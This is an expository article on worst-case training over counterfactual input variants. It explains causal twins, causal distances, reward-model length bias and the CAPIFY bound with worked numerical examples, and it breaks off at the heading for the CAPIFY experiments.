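# Worst-case training over counterfactual input variants for robustness to spurious features

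## Background: spurious features, causal models and adversarial training

Worst-case training over counterfactual input variants trains a machine-learning model so that its output does not depend on misleading features of the input. For each training example, the method generates versions in which only the misleading features and their effects differ, finds the one on which the model does worst, and trains on it. The method combines causal models with adversarial training, both of which are older ideas. Causal models describe what produces each part of an input, and therefore what else would change if one part changed. Adversarial training fits a model to the hardest version of each example instead of the original. Much of the theory concerns tabular data about people, where the misleading feature is something like race or nationality, but researchers have begun to apply it to the models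 that score chatbots' answers.

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but, unlike a causal attribute, does not help determine it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals instead of signs of disease. Such a model can do well on average and still be useless in a new hospital.

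### Why average loss favours a shortcut

Ordinary training picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output on input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label, and $\ell$ measures how far apart the two are. The average loss does not depend on why a feature correlates with the label. If a spurious feature predicts the label well and is easier to learn than the real one, using it is an easy way to lower the average loss.

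*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small, artificial setting. The inputs are long strings of plus and minus signs. The correct label depends on whether the first two signs differ, so the network has to combine two positions. The third sign is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. A two-layer network, trained in the usual way by small corrections on batches of data, learns the third sign first, and exponentially fast. Once the shortcut gives confident correct answers on most examples, the loss on them is close to zero, and training does little to move the network towards the real rule. As the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and to zero where it doesn't. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would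 have been enough to learn the real rule.

The proof applies only when the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the strings grow. When the exceptions remain a constant share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network does eventually learn the real rule, without forgetting the shortcut. Most practical cases, including answer length, look more like the second one.

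### Answer length and the reward model

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person, or another AI system, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

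$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

In this formula $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. If $y^+$ is the answer that the judge picked and $y^-$ the other one, the pairwise preference loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all the comparisons.

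*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer wins somewhat more often than not in three preference datasets, with rates of 55.7% for WebGPT (questions with long answers), 59.6% for Stack (technical questions) and 63.1% for RLCD (dialogue). Suppose a crude reward model uses only length and gives the longer answer a bonus $b$. If the longer answer wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, the average loss is lowest at $b = \log(p/(1-p))$. For RLCD, that is a bonus of about 0.54, which cuts the average loss from 0.693, the value for random guessing, to about 0.658. The reduction is small, but it is available from the first step of training and requires no understanding of the answers.

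Real reward models depend on length more than this arithmetic would suggest. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance in its data but the strongest correlation, so the imbalance can't fully explain the correlation. The models gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When they confidently preferred one, rightly or wrongly, it was usually the longer one. Rebalancing the data so that longer answers no longer won more often helped only partly. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

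RLHF passes a flaw of this sort from the reward model to the model being trained. In its ideal form, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, so a trait that is more common among high-scoring answers becomes more frequent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a trait becomes more frequent exactly when it has a positive covariance with that factor. They have a matching result for systems that draw several answers and return the one with the highest score.

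The WebGPT experiment of Singhal and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. RLHF increased the average answer length from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230, and when they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF, though Singhal and colleagues point out that the judges may also favor longer answers. These were small models from 2023, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still lists the link between reward and length as a recurring problem.

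Length may not be a spurious feature, since people seem to like longer answers. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a choice model to about 115,000 votes on Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. When two answers have equal judged accuracy and otherwise similar style, one that is a standard deviation longer (on a log scale) wins 60% of the time. By comparison, an answer with a perfect accuracy score beats an otherwise identical one that scores 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. In that sense, a reward model that scores longer answers higher is predicting its labels correctly.

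Calling length spurious is partly a decision about what the score ought to measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a sensible target: length should not affect reward when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong answer over a right one. This is a narrower goal than "global length neutrality". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger assumption, that the true reward depends only on the question and on the causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. Once these are known, length and formatting carry no further information about the true reward. Someone who thinks readers are right to want longer answers will reject this assumption, and no training method can settle the disagreement.

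Collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish spurious features from relevant ones either. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many reward functions fit the same preference data however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. A labelled pair of answers that differ in length but not in accuracy would tell those two features apart. But making such a pair requires knowing what else about an answer changes when its length does.

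### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable:

$$V_i := f_i\big(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\, U_i\big)$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$ denotes the direct causes of $V_i$ in the graph, and the noise term $U_i$ represents everything else that determines $V_i$ in a particular case. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual describes what a particular case would have looked like under an intervention if its noise terms had stayed the same.

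Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, have a two-variable example, which they base on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses a model to predict fraud, and an auditor wants to know whether its predictions discriminate by nationality. Let $N$ be 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant, and let $I$ be income on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumed graph is $N \to I$, with the equation

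$$I := 0.5 + 0.2N + U$$

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. What would his income have been if he had been an immigrant?

1. Recover the noise. Bob's values fix it: $U = 0.9 - 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$.
2. Intervene. Set $N := 0$ and keep $U$ at 0.2.
3. Recompute. Now $I = 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 = 0.7$.

Textbooks call these steps abduction, action and prediction. The result is Bob's twin, an immigrant with an income of 0.7. A twin is the variant produced by changing only the protected or spurious attribute and then updating the features it affects. By the auditor's standard, a fair model gives Bob and his twin the same prediction.

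Skipping the first step and flipping the nationality in the table gives an immigrant with an income of 0.9, whose noise term would be 0.4. This is a different person, with a larger noise term than Bob. The intervention alone doesn't give Bob's counterfactual income either, because it describes a population. If the noise averages zero, immigrants in this model earn 0.5 on average, while Bob would have earned 0.7.

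For general use, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, write the whole computation in one line. Let $F$ be the function that turns a full set of noise terms into a full set of variables, and $F^{\theta}$ the same function after an intervention that sets some variables to $\theta$ (here a value, not the model's parameters). The counterfactual of a case $v$ is then

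$$v^{\mathrm{CF}}_{\theta} = F^{\theta}\big(F^{-1}(v)\big)$$

$F^{-1}$ first recovers the noise, then $F^{\theta}$ applies the intervention and recomputes the variables. This is straightforward when the data determine the noise, for example when each equation adds a noise term that can be recovered by subtraction.

The value 0.7 depends on the equation being right. If income influenced nationality instead of the reverse, changing $N$ would leave Bob's income at 0.9. For text, nobody has such equations. Srivastava and colleagues call exact counterfactuals of an answer intractable and ask a language model to write approximate ones.

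### Adversarial training and its ball of small changes

The other ingredient comes from work on image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames the defence as two nested problems, which in the standard form look like this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

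The inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that increases the model's loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the changed input. The subscript $p$ determines how the size of a change is measured. With $p=2$ it is the straight-line distance, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The label $y$ stays the same while the input changes. This is usually safe with photographs, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. The ball is small so that the label remains correct.

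A ball is the wrong shape for a feature like nationality, length or tone. Bob is at the point $(N, I) = (1,\, 0.9)$ and his twin is at $(0,\, 0.7)$, a straight-line distance of about 1.02. A ball of radius 0.1 around Bob is far too small to reach his twin. A ball large enough to reach him also contains the point $(1,\, 0)$, a local with no income, and training would then require the same prediction for that person as for Bob. Text has the same problem. Padding an answer from 100 words to 300 is a huge change by any numerical measure but may not affect its accuracy, while deleting the word "not" is a tiny change that can make a true answer false.

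Training on the ball can even make matters worse. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked this out for linear regression, where the inner maximum has an exact form (here $\theta$ is the vector of weights on the features):

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big(y - \langle x+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y - \langle x,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

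Adversarial training adds a penalty for large weights. Suppose that a causal attribute and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. Weights of $(1, 0)$, which use only the causal attribute, then make the same predictions as weights of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which use both. But for $p=2$ the penalty on the second set of weights is only about 0.71 times the penalty on the first, because an attacker has to spread a perturbation of fixed size over two features instead of one. Training therefore favors the model that uses both features.

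For $p=\infty$, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 whether or not the model uses the spurious feature, so using it has no advantage. The advantage returns if the spurious feature has a larger scale. For example, if its values are three times as large, a weight of one third on that feature alone is enough, and the penalty also falls to one third. Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did, especially with $p=2$.

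None of this evidence comes from reward models, so it may not apply to them. Still, length looks like the kind of large-scale feature that the analysis warns about. Changing one or two words can make an answer inaccurate while barely changing its length, so training a model to withstand small edits could, if anything, make it rely on length more. Adversarial training can keep its nested structure, but the perturbation ball has to be replaced, most naturally with a set of counterfactuals that an SCM generates for each input.

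## The worst-case objective and the neighbourhood of variants

For an input $v$ with label $y$, let $\mathcal{B}_\Delta(v)$ be its variant neighbourhood, the set of counterfactual variants that takes the place of the ball. The number $\Delta$ controls how much may change besides the protected or spurious attribute. Ehyaei and colleagues state the worst-case objective for a classifier $h_\theta$ as

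$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,y)}\Big[\max_{w \in \mathcal{B}_\Delta(v)} \ell\big(h_\theta(w),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In practice, the expectation is an average over the training examples, and each example contributes the loss on its worst variant, computed with the original label. The worst variant differs between examples and changes as the model learns. If a fraud model is biased against immigrants, the worst variant of an honest taxpayer is the immigrant version, which the model is more likely to wrongly flag as fraud. The worst variant of a fraudster is the local version, which the model is more likely to miss. When the model is trained on both variants, using nationality no longer lowers its loss.

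All the causal knowledge in the objective goes into the choice of neighbourhood $\mathcal{B}_\Delta(v)$. The model can keep using the spurious feature if the neighbourhood is too small, but if it is too large, training forces the same prediction on inputs that should have different ones.

### Building the neighbourhood

Ehyaei and colleagues treat two people as similar if their noise terms are similar, whatever their protected attributes. Bob, the local with an income of 0.9, is again the example, with the equation $I := 0.5 + 0.2N + U$ and $\Delta = 0.05$.

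1. Replace every feature by its noise term, except the protected attribute, which keeps its observed value. Bob's $(N, I) = (1,\, 0.9)$ becomes $(1,\, 0.2)$.
2. Let the protected attribute take any value at no cost. The points $(1,\, 0.2)$ and $(0,\, 0.2)$ are now at distance zero from each other.
3. Let the other noise terms change by at most $\Delta$. Bob's can be anything from 0.15 to 0.25.
4. Map every resulting point back through the structural equations.

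This gives locals with incomes between 0.85 and 0.95 and immigrants with incomes between 0.65 and 0.75. The neighbourhood is two short line segments, one around Bob and one around his twin. It includes the twin but not the local with no income.

In general, let $T$ be the map in step 1, and write $T(v) = (s, u)$, where $s$ is the protected attribute and $u$ contains the noise terms of everything else. Then

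$$\mathcal{B}_\Delta(v) = \big\{\, T^{-1}(s',\, u+\delta) \;:\; s' \in \mathcal{S},\; \|\delta\| \le \Delta \,\big\}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible values of the attribute. Now hold $s'$ fixed. The point $T^{-1}(s', u)$ has the attribute set to $s'$, the old noise terms and recomputed features, so it is exactly the twin $\ddot v_{s'}$. Varying $\delta$ adds a small ball around that twin, which Ehyaei and colleagues write as $\mathcal{B}^+_\Delta(\ddot v_{s'})$. Collecting the pieces for all values of the attribute gives

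$$\mathcal{B}_\Delta(v) = \bigcup_{s' \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{B}^+_\Delta(\ddot v_{s'})$$

When $\Delta = 0$, each ball shrinks to its centre, and only the twins remain (counting the original input as one of them). The inner maximisation splits into choosing a twin and choosing a small change to it.

The union has this simple form only when $\Delta$ is small. Other categorical features, such as marital status, also have a distance between their values, and a large enough $\Delta$ allows a switch from one value to another. The switch leaves less distance for the continuous features to move. With straight-line distance, if $\Delta = 0.5$ and the switch covers a distance of 0.3, the continuous features can move at most $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$.

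Bob and his twin have the same neighbourhood, since the construction ignores which of them the data contained. Suppose the data include both Bob, labelled honest, and an immigrant with an income of 0.7, labelled a fraudster. The objective then applies both labels to the same set of points, and with the usual logarithmic loss, predicting a fraud probability of one half for everyone in the set minimises their combined loss. The objective therefore treats any difference in labels between twins as noise, whether it came from prejudice or from a real difference in behaviour.

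Step 1 keeps the protected attribute itself instead of its noise term because an intervention overrides the attribute's causes, so it can produce cases that the original equations never would. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) gives a small example. Let $V_1$ be 1 or $-1$, and let $V_2 := V_1 U_2$, where $U_2$ is 0 or 1. Let $V_2$ be the protected attribute. If $V_1 = 1$, the equation allows $V_2$ to be only 0 or 1, but an intervention can set it to $-1$, a value it can take when $V_1 = -1$. The result, $(1, -1)$, is a proper counterfactual that no value of $U_2$ generates. The choice between the attribute and its noise term makes no difference when the attribute has no causes in the graph, as is usual for gender or race, but it does matter for the length of an answer, which depends partly on the question.

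The "small balls" are round in terms of noise, but usually not in terms of features. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) had already built neighbourhoods of this kind, without a protected attribute, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. They studied advice for people whom an algorithm has refused something, such as a loan, and wanted the advice to still work after small changes in a person's circumstances. In their example, savings equal income plus noise, so a change to income changes savings by the same amount, and the circle of allowed noise changes becomes a tilted ellipse of feature changes. If the circle has radius 1, the ellipse extends about 1.62 in the direction in which income and savings rise together and about 0.62 in the direction in which one rises and the other falls, so a person who earns less and saves more is a less plausible neighbour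 than one who earns and saves a little more.

This makes the neighbourhood depend on the equations as well as the arrows. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi return to this point in a later paper, *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025). Distributionally robust optimisation trains against the worst of a set of data distributions instead of the worst version of each input. They argue that a set that includes unrealistic cases makes the model overly conservative and less accurate. A set built from the causal graph alone is narrower than one that ignores causes, but it still leaves out how strong each effect is. For Bob, an arrow from nationality to income allows a twin who earns 0.7 or one who earns 0.1.

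An ordinary ball can sometimes reduce reliance on a spurious feature too, but whether it does depends on the data. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. In their artificial data, perturbations with $p=\infty$ made the second classifier rely more on the spurious feature when that feature separated the classes more easily than the real one, and less when the real feature separated them more easily. If the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, these perturbations helped over a wide range of cases. These findings qualify the pessimistic results about balls, though a developer will seldom know which case applies. With a neighbourhood of twins, the developer chooses to vary the spurious feature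 directly.

### The distance between twins

Another way to describe the neighbourhood is as everything within a distance $\Delta$ of the input, provided that the distance is a causal one. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, show how far this can be from ordinary distance. Let gender $G$ be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and measure education $E$ and income $I$ on scales where negative values are possible. The equations are

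$$E := G + U_E, \qquad I := G + 2E + U_I$$

Consider a man with $E = 1$ and $I = 1$. His noise terms are $U_E = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $U_I = 1 - 1 - 2 = -2$. Setting $G := 0$ and recomputing gives $E = 0$ and then $I = 0 + 0 - 2 = -2$. His twin is a woman with an education of 0 and an income of $-2$. Her income is 3 units lower than his, of which 1 unit comes directly from gender and 2 come through education.

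The ordinary distance in the example adds up the differences in education and income, leaving gender out:

$$|1-0| + |1-(-2)| = 4$$

Since the example counts people as similar when they are less than 0.1 apart, the twins look like complete strangers. The causal distance adds up the differences in the noise terms instead:

$$|0-0| + |(-2)-(-2)| = 0$$

Changing only the man's gender gives the record of a woman with $E = 1$ and $I = 1$. Her ordinary distance from him is 0. But her noise terms are $U_E = 1$ and $U_I = -1$, so the causal distance is $1 + 1 = 2$. If the noise terms are interpreted as talent, as in the example, she needed more of it than he did to reach the same education and income. A classifier that ignores gender gives these two people the same score, which looks fair by ordinary distance, but it will generally give the man and his twin different scores.

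Ordinary distance is also misleading for small changes. If the man's $U_E$ rises by 0.05, his education becomes 1.05 and his income becomes 1.1, because education counts double in the income equation. The causal distance is 0.05, but the ordinary distance is 0.15, which is over the threshold of $\Delta = 0.1$. His causal neighbourhood contains this slightly more educated man and the corresponding woman, who has an education of 0.05 and an income of $-1.9$. It excludes the woman with $E = I = 1$.

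Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if such a distance is zero between twins and satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), it can depend only on the noise terms of the unprotected features. Because the distance between twins is zero, swapping either person for a twin can't change the distance between the two people. The result leaves open how to weigh the noise terms against each other.

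If gender, education and income were independent instead, the man's twin would be the woman with $E = I = 1$, and both distances would be 0.

### From protected attributes to spurious features

This construction comes from work on fairness, where the reason for giving twins the same prediction is ethical or legal. Here the reason is robustness, but the same mathematics applies with length in place of gender. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) points out that counterfactual invariance, meaning the same output across variants that differ only in spurious features, becomes the standard definition of counterfactual fairness when the feature that varies is a protected attribute.

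In the income example gender really does affect income, and a model that predicts income would be more accurate if it used gender. Fairness asks for equal treatment anyway. The case for ignoring a spurious feature is a factual one, that changing the feature would have left the correct label as it was. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, describe an association as "purely spurious" if intervening on the attribute doesn't affect the label, or the reverse. The formal condition, which Veitch and colleagues introduced, is

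$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp},\, Z$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ the input, $Z$ the spurious feature, and $X_Z^{\perp}$ the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect. The condition holds if the rest of the input carries no further information about the label once $Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp}$ are known.

Veitch and colleagues also give an example in which it fails. A model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and its developers want it to ignore whether the review is positive or negative. But a very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A lukewarm version of that review would have less detail and deserve fewer helpful votes, so training the model to give both the same score would teach it something false.

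The same can happen with answers from a chatbot. If a language model explains its reasoning better when it has more room, the short variant of a good long answer contains a worse explanation and shouldn't keep the long answer's label. A developer can avoid this by holding the causal attributes fixed along with the noise, so that the variant has a different number of words but the same explanation. Letting an attribute's effects change with it is essential for fairness, but for spurious features it is right only for effects that are irrelevant to the label.

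The case for a positive $\Delta$ is also weaker. In a fairness problem, it means that people with slightly different talents get similar predictions, which sounds reasonable. For an answer, the remaining noise terms include whatever makes it accurate, and a small change there could be a wrong date. It seems safer to set $\Delta = 0$, which leaves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,y)}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ell\big(h_\theta(\ddot v_s),\, y\big)\Big]$$

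a problem that Ehyaei and colleagues call counterfactually robust optimization. For a reward model the input is a prompt with two answers, the label is the judge's choice between them, and the variants change the length of one answer or both.

Length also takes many more values than a typical protected attribute. When the attribute is continuous, the twins form a curve, and the neighbourhood is a tube around it. The developer has to decide how far the tube extends. Ehyaei and colleagues show that, for linear models and several common loss functions, the worst-case loss over an unlimited range is finite only if the attribute's total effect on the score is zero, because even a slight effect produces arbitrarily bad scores at extreme enough values of the attribute. With a limited range, the score can still depend somewhat on the attribute, for example through a feature that also carries useful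 information. Answers have a practical maximum length, so the limited case applies to them.

Counterfactual variants are easier to make and check for spurious features, such as length, than for protected ones, such as race. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been White, including whether his parents or grandparents would have been White and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They know of no established answer. An editor can shorten a response, and other people can judge whether it is still as good. But there are many ways to cut 300 words down to 100, and no structural equation specifies which one to use.

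### Average and worst-case training on a toy scorer

Ordinary data augmentation adds variants to the training data and minimises the average loss. *MaxUp* (2020) instead proposes generating several random variants of each example and training only on the one with the highest loss. Some evidence from images suggests that the difference matters. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), adding shifted and rotated pictures to the training data did not significantly improve robustness to the worst shifts and rotations, and sometimes lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures. The paper's alternative was to train on the worst of ten random transformations.

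A toy scorer shows why averages can fail. It scores an answer as its quality plus $b$ times its length, and training learns only $b$. In the original pair, the preferred answer leads by 1 in both quality and length, so the score gap is $1+b$. In a variant with the length gap reversed, the score gap is $1-b$. The pairwise preference loss for a score gap $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

Suppose that one variant in ten reverses the length gap and the other nine keep it. The average loss is

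$$L_{\text{avg}}(b) = 0.9\,\log\big(1+e^{-(1+b)}\big) + 0.1\,\log\big(1+e^{-(1-b)}\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.9}{1+e^{1+b}} = \frac{0.1}{1+e^{1-b}}$$

Multiplying out and writing $z = e^b$ turns this into a quadratic equation:

$$e z^2 - 8z - 9e = 0, \qquad z = \frac{8+\sqrt{64+36e^2}}{2e} \approx 4.81, \qquad b = \log z \approx 1.57$$

The scorer now gives length more weight than quality. On the reversed pair the score gap is $1 - 1.57 = -0.57$, so it scores the worse answer higher because that answer is longer. At $b = 0$, every pair had a loss of 0.313. The loss on the reversed pair has since risen to 1.019, but the loss on each of the nine common variants has fallen to 0.074. The average loss, which average training minimises, has fallen to 0.168.

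Worst-case training minimises the larger of the two losses. The loss falls as the score gap grows, so the larger loss belongs to the smaller gap, which is $1-|b|$:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(b) = \log\big(1+e^{-(1-|b|)}\big)$$

This is lowest at $b = 0$. If $b$ is positive, the reversed pair is the worst variant, and training on it lowers $b$. If $b$ is negative, the original pair is the worst, and training on it raises $b$. The share of reversed variants doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is 0 as long as there is at least one. For average training the share decides everything:

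| Share of variants with the length gap reversed | Length weight $b$ from average training | Score gap on a reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.65 | −2.65 |
| 10% | 1.57 | −0.57 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows that average training gives the same result as worst-case training when the variants are exactly balanced, without a search for the worst variant. Balancing is feasible for length alone, but it is harder with several spurious features at once or with features whose imbalance nobody has measured. Worst-case training doesn't need balanced variants, but for the same reason a single invalid variant can have as much influence as a hundred valid ones.

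It also does worse on data that look like the original pair, where its loss is 0.313 instead of 0.074. That is acceptable if length is spurious, but it has no benefit if people are right to want longer answers.

Fixing the quality weight at 1 makes average training look worse than it might be. With a quality weight of 3, average training would settle at a length weight of about 1.17, and the better answer would win even on the reversed pair. If the quality weight could grow without limit, both methods could bring the loss on both pairs arbitrarily close to zero. The fixed weight represents a model with a limited ability to recognise quality, and the weaker that ability is, the more average training will use length to compensate.

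## Solving the inner maximisation

Each training step needs the worst variant of every example in the batch, or at least an estimate of its loss. If the neighbourhood is a short list of twins, training can try them all. If it includes a small ball around each twin, training has to search the balls or bound the loss inside them. For linear models, a formula gives the answer without a search.

### Listing the twins

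Suppose that $\Delta = 0$ and the attribute has $k$ possible values. The SCM generates the $k$ twins of each example once, before training, since they don't depend on the model. Each training step calculates the loss on every twin and adjusts the parameters to reduce the largest loss. This solves the inner maximisation exactly, but requires $k$ loss calculations per example instead of one.

The list of counterfactual variants gets long when several attributes vary together, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. A continuous attribute such as length needs a grid of values, and the worst value may lie between two grid points. For a linear model with linear structural equations, checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the score rises or falls steadily as the attribute increases.

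### Gradient ascent through the structural equations

A ball contains infinitely many points, so listing no longer works when $\Delta$ is positive. The usual tool in adversarial training is gradient ascent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest. For causal neighbourhoods the steps change the noise terms instead of the features. Starting from the twin with attribute value $s$, each step is

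$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big(\delta + \eta\, \nabla_\delta\, \ell\big(h_\theta(T^{-1}(s,\, u+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ moves any point outside the ball back to its edge. The gradient has to pass through $T^{-1}$, so the structural equations must be known and differentiable.

The example with gender, education and income shows what the equations contribute. They were $E := G + U_E$ and $I := G + 2E + U_I$. Suppose that a bank scores applicants by $0.5E + 0.5I$ and approves those with a positive score. Substituting the equations gives

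$$0.5E + 0.5I = 2G + 1.5\,U_E + 0.5\,U_I$$

These coefficients are total effects. The bank gives education a weight of only 0.5, but $U_E$ has a total effect of 1.5 because education also raises income. Gender has a total effect of 2 even though the bank does not use it.

The man with $E = I = 1$ has noise terms of 0 and $-2$ and a score of 1. Suppose the bank should approve him. His twin, a woman with an education of 0 and an income of $-2$, has a score of $-1$, so the bank rejects her. Let $\Delta = 0.1$ bound the sum of the absolute changes in the noise terms. Lowering $U_E$ by 0.1 does the most harm within this budget, reducing the score by 0.15. The worst variant is therefore a woman with an education of $-0.1$, an income of $-2.2$ and a score of $-1.15$. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score, the loss is 0.313 for the man, 1.313 for his twin and 1.425 for the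 worst variant.

Gradient ascent finds this point easily because the score is linear. The loss of a neural network can have several peaks, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. The loss it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst loss, and failing to find a high loss doesn't prove that the model is robust. The search is also slow, because ten steps from each of two twins add twenty gradient calculations per example.

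### The first-order bound in CAPIFY

Ehyaei and colleagues propose a method that they call CAPIFY, which replaces most of the search with a penalty. It starts from an upper bound. Let $f_s(\delta)$ be the loss on twin $s$ after its noise terms change by $\delta$, and approximate this function by a straight line:

$$|f_s(\delta) - f_s(0)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla f_s(0)| + \gamma_s, \qquad \gamma_s = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\Delta} \big|f_s(\delta) - f_s(0) - \delta^\top\nabla f_s(0)\big|$$

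The first term on the right is the change along the line, which is at most $\Delta\|\nabla f_s(0)\|_*$, and $\gamma_s$ is the largest error of the line inside the ball. Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest effect that a change of size 1 can have. When the size of a change is the sum of its absolute entries, as in the bank example, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient.

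Taking the maximum over twins, and adding the loss on the original input, gives the bound

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{B}_\Delta(v)} \ell\big(h_\theta(w),y\big) \;\le\; \ell\big(h_\theta(v),y\big) + \max_s \ell\big(h_\theta(\ddot v_s),y\big) + \max_s\big(\Delta\|\nabla f_s(0)\|_* + \gamma_s\big)$$

For the bank's customer, the terms are 0.313 for the loss on the original, 1.313 for the loss on the worst twin, 0.110 for the slope and 0.002 for the error of the line. They total 1.738, while the true maximum is 1.425. Almost all of the excess comes from the loss on the original. The bound would hold without it, because the original is one of the twins, but including it may still help in practice by keeping training close to ordinary training.

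CAPIFY then minimises a simpler expression:

$$\ell\big(h_\theta(v),y\big) + \mu_1 \max_s \ell\big(h_\theta(\ddot v_s),y\big) + \mu_2\,\gamma(\Delta, v) + \mu_3\,\|\nabla f(v)\|_*$$

The $\mu_1$ term is the loss on the worst twin and the only term that involves the protected attribute. The $\mu_2$ term penalises a loss that curves sharply within the ball, and the $\mu_3$ term penalises one that is steep. These last two terms apply to the original input but not to its twins, which saves computation but means the expression is no longer an upper bound. In the bank example, the slope at the original is only about a third of the slope at the twin.

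The experiments set all three coefficients to 1. The bound weights the gradient by $\Delta$, so for $\Delta = 0.05$ CAPIFY penalises the gradient twenty times as heavily as the bound would. The method still has to search, because $\gamma$ is itself a maximum over the ball. But $\gamma$ is zero for a linear function and shrinks with the square of $\Delta$ for a smooth one, so errors in finding it matter less.

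### The CAPIFY experiments

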